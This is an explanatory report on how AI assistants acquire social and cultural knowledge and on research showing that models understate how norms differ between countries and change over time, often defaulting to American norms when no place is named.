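# Training AI assistants to notice when their social and cultural knowledge is out of date or local

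## What does it mean for social knowledge to be out of date or local?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude how much to tip a waiter, what to wear to a funeral, whether a word is rude, or whether a landlord may keep a deposit. The answers draw on knowledge of manners, slang, attitudes and law, much of which holds only in certain places and for a limited time. An assistant can go wrong by giving a rule that has since changed (stale knowledge) or by giving one country's rule to a person in another (local knowledge).

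Tipping shows both problems. *Americans will tip poor or terrible restaurant service, while Europeans will not*, a YouGov survey of the United States and seven European countries, found that 77% of American diners and 78% of German ones normally tip waiting staff, compared with 37% in France and 24% in Denmark. The most common tip among Americans is 20% of the bill, while Europeans who tip mostly leave 5% or 10%. The typical American tip has also risen, from 10% in the 1950s to 15% in the 1970s and 1980s and 15% to 25% by 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Advice to leave 15% was therefore sound in Chicago in 1980, but 15% is now at the low end there and would be an unusually large tip in Copenhagen. A traveller's question "how much should I tip?" is underspecified, meaning that the right answer depends on a place, date or group that the user has not named.

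### How a model acquires social knowledge

An AI assistant is built on a large language model, which gets most of its knowledge during pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous collection of text and adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). After trillions of tokens, the model can plausibly continue almost any text and has learned many facts and customs. The basic procedure doesn't attach a date or place to those facts. An etiquette column from 1985 and a forum thread from 2025 both change the same parameters, and their origin matters only to the extent that the wording reveals it.

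Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on sample requests paired with good answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this step as drawing out and formatting abilities the model already has, more than teaching new ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Some rewards come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Others come from human preferences. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that developers collect people's rankings of competing answers, train a second model to predict those rankings, and use its scores as the reward.

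The Allen Institute for AI documented every stage of this process in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). It pretrained the Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then, in a shorter stage, on long documents. Training the larger of the two reasoning models took about 56 days, including roughly nine for post-training. What an assistant has learned about tipping or funerals therefore probably comes mostly from pretraining. Post-training has more influence on how the assistant uses what it learned, such as whether it names a country, asks a question or admits doubt.

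A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 30 April 2026 as that model's cutoff, so a rule that changed in the summer of 2026 is missing from its training text. In its *Models overview*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, separates the training data cutoff from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For one model on sale in spring 2026, the training data ran to January 2026 but the reliable knowledge only to August 2025. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that effective cutoffs also often differ drastically from the dates developers report.

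Training text has a geographical slant as well as an end date. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted occurrences of 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms in public training data. In the six pretraining collections they examined, American forms made up 73% to 87% of the spelling matches and 61% to 75% of the vocabulary matches. American forms were also more common in all 21 post-training datasets, making up 76% of nearly 29 million occurrences. Spelling is only a proxy for custom, since a page in American English may describe a Japanese funeral. But people who write in American English probably take American customs for granted more often than other writers do, so the United States is a likely default place, meaning the country or region whose rules a model applies when the user names none.

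### Four faults behind a wrong answer

Bad social advice can have four causes, and they need different fixes. Suppose an assistant recommends a 15% tip in New York because most of its training text on tipping dates from the 1980s. Its knowledge is stale, meaning that it was true when people wrote the text but no longer is. Training on newer text would correct it.

If an assistant tells a traveller to tip 20% in Denmark, newer text would not fix the mistake, because the figure is current but comes from another country. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this error "scope inflation": treating one culture's norm as binding on everyone. Their example is the rule in Chinese dining etiquette against sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, a gesture that recalls funeral ritual. An assistant inflates the rule's scope if it scolds someone from outside that tradition for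 doing this.

Sometimes people in the same place and year disagree about a norm. The German broadcaster DW contrasts waiters and hairdressers, whom many people tip automatically, with coffee-shop baristas and self-service kiosks, where customers are unsure. According to National Geographic's *The 'tipflation'*, two thirds of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2023 that changing tipping etiquette confused them, and 63% of US residents took a negative view of tipping in a 2025 Bankrate survey. Even a model with complete knowledge of American life could not give a single correct figure for tipping at a kiosk. It would have to describe the disagreement, because presenting one side as the custom would be wrong even if half the country agreed with it.

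In the remaining case, the model never had the knowledge. A custom may belong to a small community whose members seldom write about it online, or an event may fall after the training cutoff. Anthropic had this problem with news about its own products. In June 2026 it suspended access to two Claude models to comply with US export controls, then restored access on 1 July. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted Anthropic's standing instructions to Claude, which describe the suspension and add that Claude "knows about them only from this notice".

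When a rule changes after the cutoff, the model has both stale and missing knowledge, since it still has the old rule and lacks the new one. This is worse than a gap alone. The old rule may have decades of consistent text behind it, so the model can state it fluently and with high confidence, whereas a custom that nobody wrote down at least leaves room for doubt. Knowledge can just as easily be both stale and local. A 1980 American guidebook's advice to tip 15% in Copenhagen is an example, and updating it to current American practice would make it worse.

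### What people do and what they approve of

A question about manners can concern what most people do or what most people approve or disapprove of. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) called the first descriptive norms and the second injunctive norms. To demonstrate the difference, they tucked a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car in a hospital car park and watched from hiding to see whether returning drivers dropped it on the ground. They had cleaned the floor beforehand for some drivers and covered it in rubbish for others.

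Of the 139 drivers, 11% littered on the clean floor and 41% on the dirty one. In half the cases, an accomplice first walked past and dropped a handbill, which drew the driver's attention to the state of the floor. In those cases, 6% littered on the clean floor and 54% on the dirty one, compared with 14% and 32% when the accomplice merely walked by. Public disapproval of littering was strong and the same for every driver, but their behaviour followed the evidence of what other people had done, especially when they had just noticed it.

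Practice and opinion also differ on tipping. YouGov found that 77% of American diners normally tip waiters, but in a related survey 56% of Americans said they would prefer a higher minimum wage for waiting staff and no expected tips. An assistant that inferred one from the other could wrongly tell a researcher that Americans are content with the system, or tell a tourist not to tip.

People also misjudge what others approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would. Language models learn about norms largely from what people write about them, so a widespread mistake about what others think can appear in the training text as fact.

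### How slang, etiquette, attitudes and law change

Drift is change over time in a norm, a word's meaning, an attitude or a law, and it takes a different form in each. A law changes by a deliberate act, usually on a stated day, and an official text settles most questions about it once the place and date are known. For example, National Geographic notes that states such as California and Nevada have abolished the lower minimum wage for tipped workers, so a waiter's legal minimum wage can be stated exactly for each state. An assistant's answer can become completely wrong on the day the law changes.

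The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody has a simple way to change a social norm on purpose, as a parliament can change a law. Norms may last for generations and then change abruptly, as did the norm that let people smoke in public without asking permission. Guidebooks and advice columns describe rules of etiquette but have no power to settle them, and two good guides may differ.

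Changes in attitudes are better documented, because survey researchers can ask the public the same question years apart. The result is the share of people who hold a view, rather than a rule. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms and compared their answers with data from twenty years earlier. Norms had become more permissive overall but stricter on the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour, so a model could not bring old etiquette up to date by assuming that every norm has loosened.

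Slang is probably the fastest of the four to change and the hardest to check. A word can spread among teenagers in one city, change meaning as outsiders adopt it, and sound dated to its first users before a dictionary records it. Slang can only be checked against current use within a particular group, so age and community can matter as much as country.

### Confidence, abstention and retrieval

No model will get every custom right, so it matters whether its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Calibration is how closely the two match. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p.

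A model's confidence can match its accuracy on average but not for each culture it is asked about. For example, a model might answer 100 questions about manners, half of them about the United States, with 80% confidence each time. It could be right on 80% of them overall but less often on those about other countries.

| Questions about | Answers | Confidence | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
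| United States | 50 | 80% | 47 | 94% |
| Elsewhere | 50 | 80% | 33 | 66% |
| All places | 100 | 80% | 80 | 80% |

The model is 14 points too cautious about the United States and 14 points too sure about everywhere else, so the errors cancel and its calibration looks perfect over all 100 questions. A stricter test requires confidence to match accuracy within each group g of questions: P(correct | confidence = p, group = g) = p. The groups could also be time periods, since caution about long-settled customs can hide overconfidence about recent changes.

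A second model that gave 94% confidence on the American questions and 66% on the others would pass the stricter test without getting any more answers right. The separate figures help when the model may abstain, or decline to answer because it is too unsure. Suppose both models answer only when their confidence is above 75%. The model with a uniform 80% answers everything and gets 20 questions wrong. The second model answers only the 50 American questions and gets three wrong, but by declining the other 50 it also gives up 33 correct answers.

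Developers already train and test for this behaviour. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding where a model's training text ends, found that Grok 4's refusals rose sharply for questions about late 2024, at about the point where the quality of its answers fell. Anthropic (2026) asked its models factual questions on 41 subjects without letting them look anything up, and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Claude Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong ones, so it declined less often.

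A model that doubts its knowledge can do more than refuse to answer. A model with variation awareness, which knows that tips differ between countries even if it lacks the Danish figure, can ask where the user is. It can also use retrieval, which means fetching documents from a database or the web to read before it answers. OpenAI lists web search among the tools that GPT-6 Astra supports. Retrieval can supply a rule that changed after the cutoff or a custom that the training text never contained, but the model needs the missing place and date to search as much as it does to answer. A search for "how much to tip" that doesn't name a country may well return American advice.

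## How well do models know that everyday norms differ between countries?

Leading models predict fairly well which behaviours people in a given country find acceptable, but they are much worse at predicting how countries differ. Their estimates make societies look too similar, and for many behaviours they barely identify which societies are stricter. When a user names no country, models often default to American or Western norms.

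### Tests built from an etiquette guide

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025), an influential early test, used rules from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website about customs around the world. GPT-4 turned these rules into 2,633 short situations from 75 countries. In one, Sarah goes to a friend's home for dinner and starts eating with her left hand. The model being tested must say whether this was socially acceptable by answering "yes", "no" or "neutral", where "neutral" means the behaviour neither follows nor breaks a local norm. The situations contain no clue to the country, so the researchers could choose how much to reveal. They gave the model the country alone ("India"), the country with a general value such as cleanliness, or the exact rule ("Avoid eating food with your left hand").

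Given only the country, the best models of the time answered 51% to 56% of the questions correctly, where random guessing would get about 33%. Adding the general value raised this to between 59% and 63%. Given the exact rule, GPT-4 reached 88% and no other model passed 82%, while two human annotators scored 96%. Students from India, China and South Korea scored 92% on situations from their own countries when given the country and the value. The student test covered only 12 situations per country, and few people would do as well across 75 countries, but the result suggests that the questions usually have answers that locals recognise.

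The models leaned towards approval. Given the country alone, five of the best models were right on 75% of the acceptable behaviours, 43% of the violations and 26% of the neutral cases. GPT-4 wrote the neutral stories around a norm from a different part of the world, so a model that treated the foreign norm as general would get them wrong. But some of these labels are debatable. In one neutral story, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house and offers some of the meal to another friend who arrives unexpectedly. Many people would call this acceptable rather than neutral, so the low score on neutral cases probably overstates how often models misapply foreign norms.

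*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) lists two NormAd scores for GPT-5, a newer model, and both are below 60%. *CURE* (2025) objects that tests of this kind compare each answer with one fixed label and can't show whether a model understands why a behaviour is appropriate. *Cultural Compass* (2026) points out that current benchmarks do not separate norms between people, such as table manners, from norms for how an AI system should talk to a person.

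Scores also depend heavily on the form of the question. *CultureForest* (2026), which also draws on the Cultural Atlas, poses each of its 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions in three ways. On multiple choice, every leading model scored above 90%. Scores fell to between 25% and 53% when the models had to judge each of the four options separately and get all four right. The third version had no options, and the researchers scored the open answers from −100 to 100 by how well they respected three local norms. The leading models averaged 33 to 60, and each model's best and worst countries were 72 to 89 points apart. Users rarely provide a list of options, so the open answers better indicate what an assistant would do.

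Liang and colleagues found that models tended to make opposite errors in two test formats. When models had to label a norm as universal or culture-specific, they more often mistook universal norms for local ones, and GPT-4.1 did so 70% of the time. When they considered one country at a time, they more often tied a local norm to a country it did not come from. The worst model did this for 33% of local norms. A single benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model exaggerates or understates cultural differences.

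Another limit of NormAd and CultureForest is that each country has its own set of situations, so neither test can measure how large a difference a model predicts between two countries' norms. Measuring this requires ratings of the same behaviour from people in every country.

### Two separate errors across 90 societies

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* is based on the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a survey in which people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario combines one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park.

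Among the 90 societies, those that put more moral weight on care and liberty than on purity were more permissive in general, especially about vulgar behaviour. But they were stricter about behaviour that has bad consequences in a particular situation. A model therefore can't infer each local norm from how liberal a country is overall.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested four models against this survey. They named a society and a scenario and asked for the average rating people there would give, as a number only. They asked five times for each combination and averaged the replies. After testing GPT-5, they publicly registered two predictions based on its results, then confirmed both in GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

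A model can make two independent errors here. It can misjudge the size of the differences between societies, or it can misjudge their pattern, meaning which societies are stricter and which are more permissive. To measure size, the researchers divided the spread (standard deviation) of the model's estimates across societies by the spread of the survey averages. A ratio of 1 means that the model's differences are as large as the measured ones, and 0.5 means that they are half as large. To measure pattern, they calculated the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies. An invented scenario with four societies shows that either error can occur without the other:

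| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Society D | Size ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | | |
| Model X | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Model Y | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A model can rank the societies perfectly but halve the distances between them, or it can get the overall spread right but match scores to societies no better than chance. The tested models made both errors. The table below gives their averages, along with the correlation across the 150 scenarios within a single society.

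| Model | Size ratio | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

All four models understated the differences between societies, predicting them at less than half their measured size. Some of the measured variation is due to chance, because each survey average comes from a limited number of people. Correcting for this changes the ratios of predicted to measured differences only slightly, to between 0.47 and 0.54, and the correlations across societies to between 0.26 and 0.40. The uncorrected correlation was below 0.30 for 49% to 66% of the scenarios, depending on the model.

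The high correlations in the last column show that the models have learned a lot about manners. In the average society, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were closer to the local average than 82% of respondents' own ratings were. For the other models, the figure was 46% to 58%. Similarly, in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, six models estimated American norms in 555 scenarios more accurately than the average person did. But a model can do well within each society by relying on what most societies have in common. If people nearly everywhere prefer quiet talk to angry shouting, one set of ratings will fit most countries fairly well. A good result for the United States is therefore weak evidence that a model can advise someone in Vietnam.

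Eriksson and colleagues could not determine why the differences shrink. The models may lack knowledge of particular societies, or they may have it and fail to turn it into numbers. A general tendency to give middling numbers does not explain the shrinkage, because within each society the models spread their ratings more widely than the survey respondents did. The differences still shrank when the researchers reworded the question and when they used a scale from 0 to 100.

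The survey's samples were not nationally representative. On average, 70% of respondents were students, and the mean age was 28. This could explain some of the mismatch over which societies are stricter, but asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised the correlation with students' ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30. The survey's national averages on three broader values, including belief in God, also correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from representative surveys. The survey is probably a reasonable guide to how countries differ, but representative data on everyday norms would be better evidence.

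### Which behaviours and societies models get right

The models were far better at judging how societies differ on some behaviours than on others. For GPT-5, the average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The correlations for the other three models followed much the same order.

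The models were best at identifying which societies were stricter when the behaviour was one that people tend to call vulgar. The survey asked respondents what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as its main problem. The more often they chose vulgarity over inconsiderateness or a lack of sense, the better the models did, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies differed on each scenario. The researchers suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, but they call this provisional because the survey covers only 15 behaviours. If they are right, assistants are least reliable about ordinary conduct, where travellers are also least likely to suspect a difference and ask about it.

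Models made smaller errors for more developed societies. Across 85 societies, the correlation between a model's error and the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy, ranged from −0.52 to −0.77. People in more developed societies also tended to have norms closer to the world average and to distinguish more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios. Both features make a society easier to estimate, even for a model that knows nothing special about it. When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for them, most of the link with development disappeared, and in some models all of it did, so they advise caution about concluding that models know rich countries better. Sharp distinctions and development are so closely correlated (0.71) that the data can't fully separate their effects.

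A further analysis tested how well models captured each society's differences from the world average. For every point by which a society's rating differed from that average, GPT-5's estimate moved by about 0.25 points in Western societies and 0.38 points in Asian ones. The other three models also did best on Asian societies, although the margins of error often overlapped. NormAd, however, found higher accuracy for English-speaking countries than for African and Islamic ones. Models may therefore give more correct answers about Western countries without knowing more about how those countries differ from others.

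### Asking in the local language

Most of these questions were in English, which might have hidden knowledge that a model learned from text in other languages. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in a local survey language. Accuracy improved a little, with the correlation across societies rising by 0.04 to 0.12 and the typical error falling by 0.02 to 0.11 points on the five-point range. The models' answers also differed more between societies, which removed 22% to 69% of the shrinkage.

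Changing the language of a question can make a model's answers differ more between countries without making them more accurate. The researchers asked four models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When the models used each country's own language, their answers differed more between countries, but the extra variation matched the survey better in only two of the models.

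Algeria and Saudi Arabia provided an especially clean test because people in both countries had filled in the same Arabic questionnaire. The researchers measured how much of the surveyed difference between the two countries each model reproduced, with 1 meaning all of it and 0 none. Scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic, so no model reproduced more than a tenth of the difference in either language. An assistant can treat a question in Arabic as a clue to where the user lives, but many countries remain possible. Even if the user names Algeria or Saudi Arabia, the model's estimate of that country's norms may not reflect how they differ from the other's.

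Liang and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem in all 21 models they tested. When models attributed a norm to the wrong country, they could choose one neighbouring country or two distant ones, and they chose the neighbour 1.2 to 6.4 percentage points more often than either distant country. Models seem to know roughly which customs belong to which region, but are less able to tell apart countries within a region.

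### When the user names no country

Many users don't say where they are. To find out what models assume in that case, Eriksson and colleagues had each model rate the 150 scenarios again with no society named. They compared these default ratings with that model's estimates for each of the 90 societies. The United States was the closest match for three models and the second closest, just behind Australia, for Claude Opus 4.6.

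The models' default ratings were close to their estimates for the United States, even though those estimates weren't typical of the ones they gave for other countries. When the researchers ranked each model's 90 sets of estimates by closeness to the average of the others, the United States came between 40th and 81st. The default ratings also didn't match American opinion especially well. When the researchers ranked countries by how closely people's survey answers matched the default ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th. The models' estimates for the United States therefore differ from the norms Americans reported, so an American who doesn't mention a country may also get inaccurate advice.

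These default ratings are only numbers, and in conversation an assistant could still ask where the user lives or mention that customs vary. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) examined full answers. The benchmark tests whether assistants use what people have revealed about themselves in earlier conversations. Some of its questions depend on location, such as a request for reliable mobile phone carriers. Without the earlier conversations, four models gave an answer suited to the user's location only 8% to 11% of the time, compared with over 99% when the researchers stated the location.

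The low figure alone does not show a bias, since no model can guess where an unknown person lives. Stronger evidence is that most answers assumed the United States or another Western country, and the models did not consistently say that the answer depended on location or ask where the user lived. Even answers that fitted no single country were often centred on the West. The user gets no sign that the model has assumed a country, and the same can happen with laws and units of measurement. Okite and colleagues tested smaller, cheaper models such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones. Their design can detect an unstated assumption about place, but it can't show whether what a model knows about that place is accurate.

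Models' default answers do not appear to be American on every subject. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil, and again with no culture named. They collected 20 metaphors for each combination of culture and concept, turned them into numerical representations of meaning, and measured how close the metaphors it gave when no culture was named were to each country's.

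For time and death, the model's default metaphors were mostly closer to American ones than to other countries'. For family, there was no significant difference. For success, they were closer to Japan's than to the United States', and for freedom, they were closer to the United States' than to India's but closest to Brazil's. Of the 20 comparisons, six showed the default closer to the United States, two showed it closer to another country, and twelve were inconclusive. The two results closer to another country were among the weakest of the significant ones, and one or two significant results could easily arise by chance in 20 comparisons. The study also covers only one model writing in English, and readers can infer little about how to behave at a funeral from a metaphor for death. The results do show that researchers need to check for a Western default in each subject separately.

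Naming a culture led to a different problem, repetition. When Chang and colleagues asked for Indian metaphors for death, 17 of the 20 used the same image from Hindu philosophy, in which a clay pot shatters and the air inside it rejoins the sky. Most of the Chinese metaphors described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. Both images are authentic, but a model that repeats one nearly every time makes it seem as if a whole country thinks about death in the same way.

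## How well do models follow changes in attitudes and customs?

Models understate changes over time, much as they understate differences between countries. When public opinion has changed a lot, their answers for an earlier and a later year usually differ in the right direction, but often by only a quarter to two thirds of the real amount. They also predict changes that never happened, and adding a year to the question rarely makes the answer more accurate. Most of this evidence is about attitudes to topics such as religion, abortion and government, rather than everyday manners.

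### Why a test of change needs repeated surveys

Suppose that 60% of a country's people approved of something in 2000 and 40% did in 2020. A model that answers 40% for both years would get a perfect score if tested only against the 2020 survey. To detect the error, researchers need survey results for the same question in the same country from at least two years, and they must ask the model about each year separately.

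Two international survey programmes supply data on changing attitudes. The World Values Survey (WVS) has completed seven rounds, or waves, since 1981. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), the WVS keeps most questions consistent and reuses its earlier translations, so a change of wording is less likely to be mistaken for a change of opinion. The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) covers one topic a year, such as religion or family, and returns to each about once a decade.

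*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from both programmes to test models. The test has 10,360 pairs, each made up of the same question about the same country in an older and a newer year. The pairs cover 408 questions and 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. In France, for example, the share who agreed that people worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs fell from 46.5% in 2010 to 17.4% in 2020. Six models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, received each question twice with only the year changed, and estimated the percentage of people who would choose each answer.

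### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

The most popular answer can stay the same while opinion changes a great deal. In Bangladesh, most people in 1996 thought that army rule was a very bad way to govern the country. "Very bad" was still the most common answer in 2018, but its share had fallen from 70% to 39%. Saha and colleagues therefore compared the full spread of answers, using the running total at each step of the scale:

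| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 39.0% | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The average of the first three gaps is 25.2 percentage points, so the distance between the two surveys is about 0.25. For K evenly spaced answers, with F(j) as the running total at answer j, the formula is:

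W = (|F_old(1) − F_new(1)| + ... + |F_old(K−1) − F_new(K−1)|) / (K − 1)

This normalised Wasserstein distance is 0 when two sets of answers match and 1 when everyone has moved from one end of the scale to the other. A move from "very bad" to "fairly bad" counts for less than a move from "very bad" to "very good". The same formula gives the distance between a model's estimate and a survey, or between a model's estimates for two years.

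Saha and colleagues called a pair stable if the two surveys were at most 0.03 apart, since chance can produce a difference of about that size between two samples of 500 people. They called changes of 0.10 to 0.20 strong and larger ones very strong. For each model, they also removed the quarter of question-and-country combinations on which its undated answer was furthest from every available survey. Without this step, gaps in a model's knowledge of a country could be mistaken for a failure to follow change.

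### Scores for change and for stability

An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the survey result. The table shows how often each model's estimates were accurate for both years. The last column shows how often they would have been if the model had ignored the years and given its undated answer twice.

| Real change | Range across six models | GPT-5.4 | Undated answer used twice |
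|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 54–80% | 80% | 64–88% |
| Moderate | 44–66% | 66% | 48–68% |
| Strong | 23–37% | 37% | 16–25% |
| Very strong | 10–20% | 20% | 0% |

Part of the decline is arithmetic, because one fixed answer can be close to both surveys when they are similar but can't be within 0.10 of both when they are more than 0.20 apart. The last column is therefore the fairer comparison. Models did better than a fixed answer when opinion had changed a lot, so they contain some information about how attitudes have changed. When opinion had changed little or moderately, a fixed answer that ignored the year did better.

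Even where opinion had changed at least moderately, a model's two estimates were usually both closer to the same survey. This happened in 80% to 87% of those pairs. Each estimate was closer to the survey from its own year in only 9% to 15%.

The median size ratio (predicted change divided by real change) ranged across models from 0.38 to 0.50 for strong changes and from 0.26 to 0.40 for very strong ones. These figures exclude cases where a model gave identical estimates for both years, which made up 10% to 33% of very strong changes, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 had the lowest median for very strong changes but isn't necessarily the worst model, because it gave identical estimates least often and its median may include many small movements where other models made none.

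Models did better on the direction of change. The researchers compared the change in a model's running totals with the change in the survey's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two changes have the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they have opposite directions. The median score was 0.84 to 0.92 for very strong changes, but only 0.21 to 0.50 for moderate ones.

Models also predicted changes when opinion was stable. In 30% to 36% of stable pairs, a model's two estimates differed by more than 0.03, but they differed by 0.10 or more in only 3% to 10%. Correcting the models by enlarging every predicted change would therefore make these errors larger.

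The models' accuracy on large changes varied widely by subject. For strong and very strong changes combined, they were accurate on both years for 40% of ISSP pairs about family, but only 17% of WVS pairs about democracy and political engagement. They got the direction of change right for 94% of the family pairs and about half of the democracy pairs, which is no better than chance. Yet democracy was one of their best WVS subjects when opinion was stable.

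In the WVS data, accuracy also differed more between regions after large changes. On stable questions, the models were 71% to 73% accurate for Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. After large changes, accuracy was 35% for Western countries, 19% for sub-Saharan Africa and 16% for the Middle East and North Africa. The regional gap was much smaller in the ISSP data, so its size is uncertain. But a good score at one date doesn't guarantee that a model has followed a country's changes.

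### Countries' paths on a map of values

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, studied how a country's values change as a whole. They used the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two axes using answers to ten WVS questions. The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. A country is nearer the traditional end if its people attach more importance to God, national pride and obedience in children, and nearer the secular end if they are more accepting of abortion. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values. A country is nearer the self-expression end if its people are more trusting of others, more accepting of homosexuality and more willing to sign petitions.

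The researchers put the answers on a common scale and averaged them for each axis. They did the same with estimates from four models: GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. All 40 countries had taken part in three or four surveys between about 1999 and 2023, so the researchers could trace each country's movement across the map.

The models placed countries well at a single moment. Given a country but no year, they placed it on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position, while the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. In most comparisons, the differences between countries were also about as large as in the survey, whereas Eriksson and colleagues found that models halved the differences in everyday norms. Models may do better on these values because people write more about religion and abortion than about reading a newspaper in a waiting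 room. The WVS also publishes its results, so models may have learned some of them directly.

Daryani and colleagues drew an arrow from each country's first surveyed position to its last, and a second arrow between the model's estimates for the same years. The angle between the arrows shows whether the model got the direction right, and the ratio of their lengths shows how much of the change it captured. For the 36 countries that moved appreciably, the angle was below 90° in 83% to 92% of cases and below 45° in 50% to 69%. Random directions would give 50% and 25%.

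This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly every country moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could score well by moving every country in the same direction. The researchers therefore shuffled the steps in each model's path, so that its movement for 2005 to 2012, for example, might be compared with the country's real movement for 2012 to 2017. If the path reflects when a country changed, shuffling should make the match worse. It clearly did for Gemini and barely did for Claude, but it had no significant effect for GPT-5.5 or Qwen. Most countries had only two steps to swap, so the test is rather insensitive. Among the 14 countries with three steps, GPT-5.5's paths also reflected the timing to some extent, but Qwen's still did not.

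All four models underestimated how far countries moved. For the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, the median size ratio was 0.45 for Claude, 0.56 for Gemini, 0.58 for GPT-5.5 and 0.68 for Qwen. Qwen came closest to the right distance, but its estimates showed no sign of reflecting when the changes happened.

The models predicted too much movement for countries that hardly changed. Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus moved a median of 0.097 units, compared with 0.113 to 0.170 in the models' estimates. Four countries are too few to establish a pattern, and random errors in two nearby positions tend to increase the distance between them. Saha and colleagues found better evidence of the same fault in thousands of stable pairs, for which models predicted changes that had not happened.

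India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe each moved one way and then turned back. Daryani and colleagues judged that a model had reproduced a reversal if its path turned by at least 120° at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and country passed. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned by 150°, close to the real 146°, but covered only 19% of the distance. Missed reversals could lead to especially bad advice, since an assistant might tell someone that a country is still becoming more liberal after its people have begun to move the other way.

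### Which period does an undated answer resemble?

People seldom name a year when they ask what a country thinks. Three studies compared models' undated answers with surveys from different periods, and at first sight they disagree:

| Study | Named in the question | Countries compared | Closest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Neither country nor year | 5 to 8 per model | The newest, on average |
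| Daryani and colleagues | Country | 36 | The newest on average, but for only 36–58% of individual countries |
| Saha and colleagues | Country | Up to 72 | The newest for 46–48% of question-and-country combinations |

Liu and colleagues used 75 questions that appeared in each of the last three waves of the World Values Survey. They concluded that models are closest to current opinion, and suggested two reasons: the people who rate models' answers during post-training hold today's views, and the internet contains more text from recent years.

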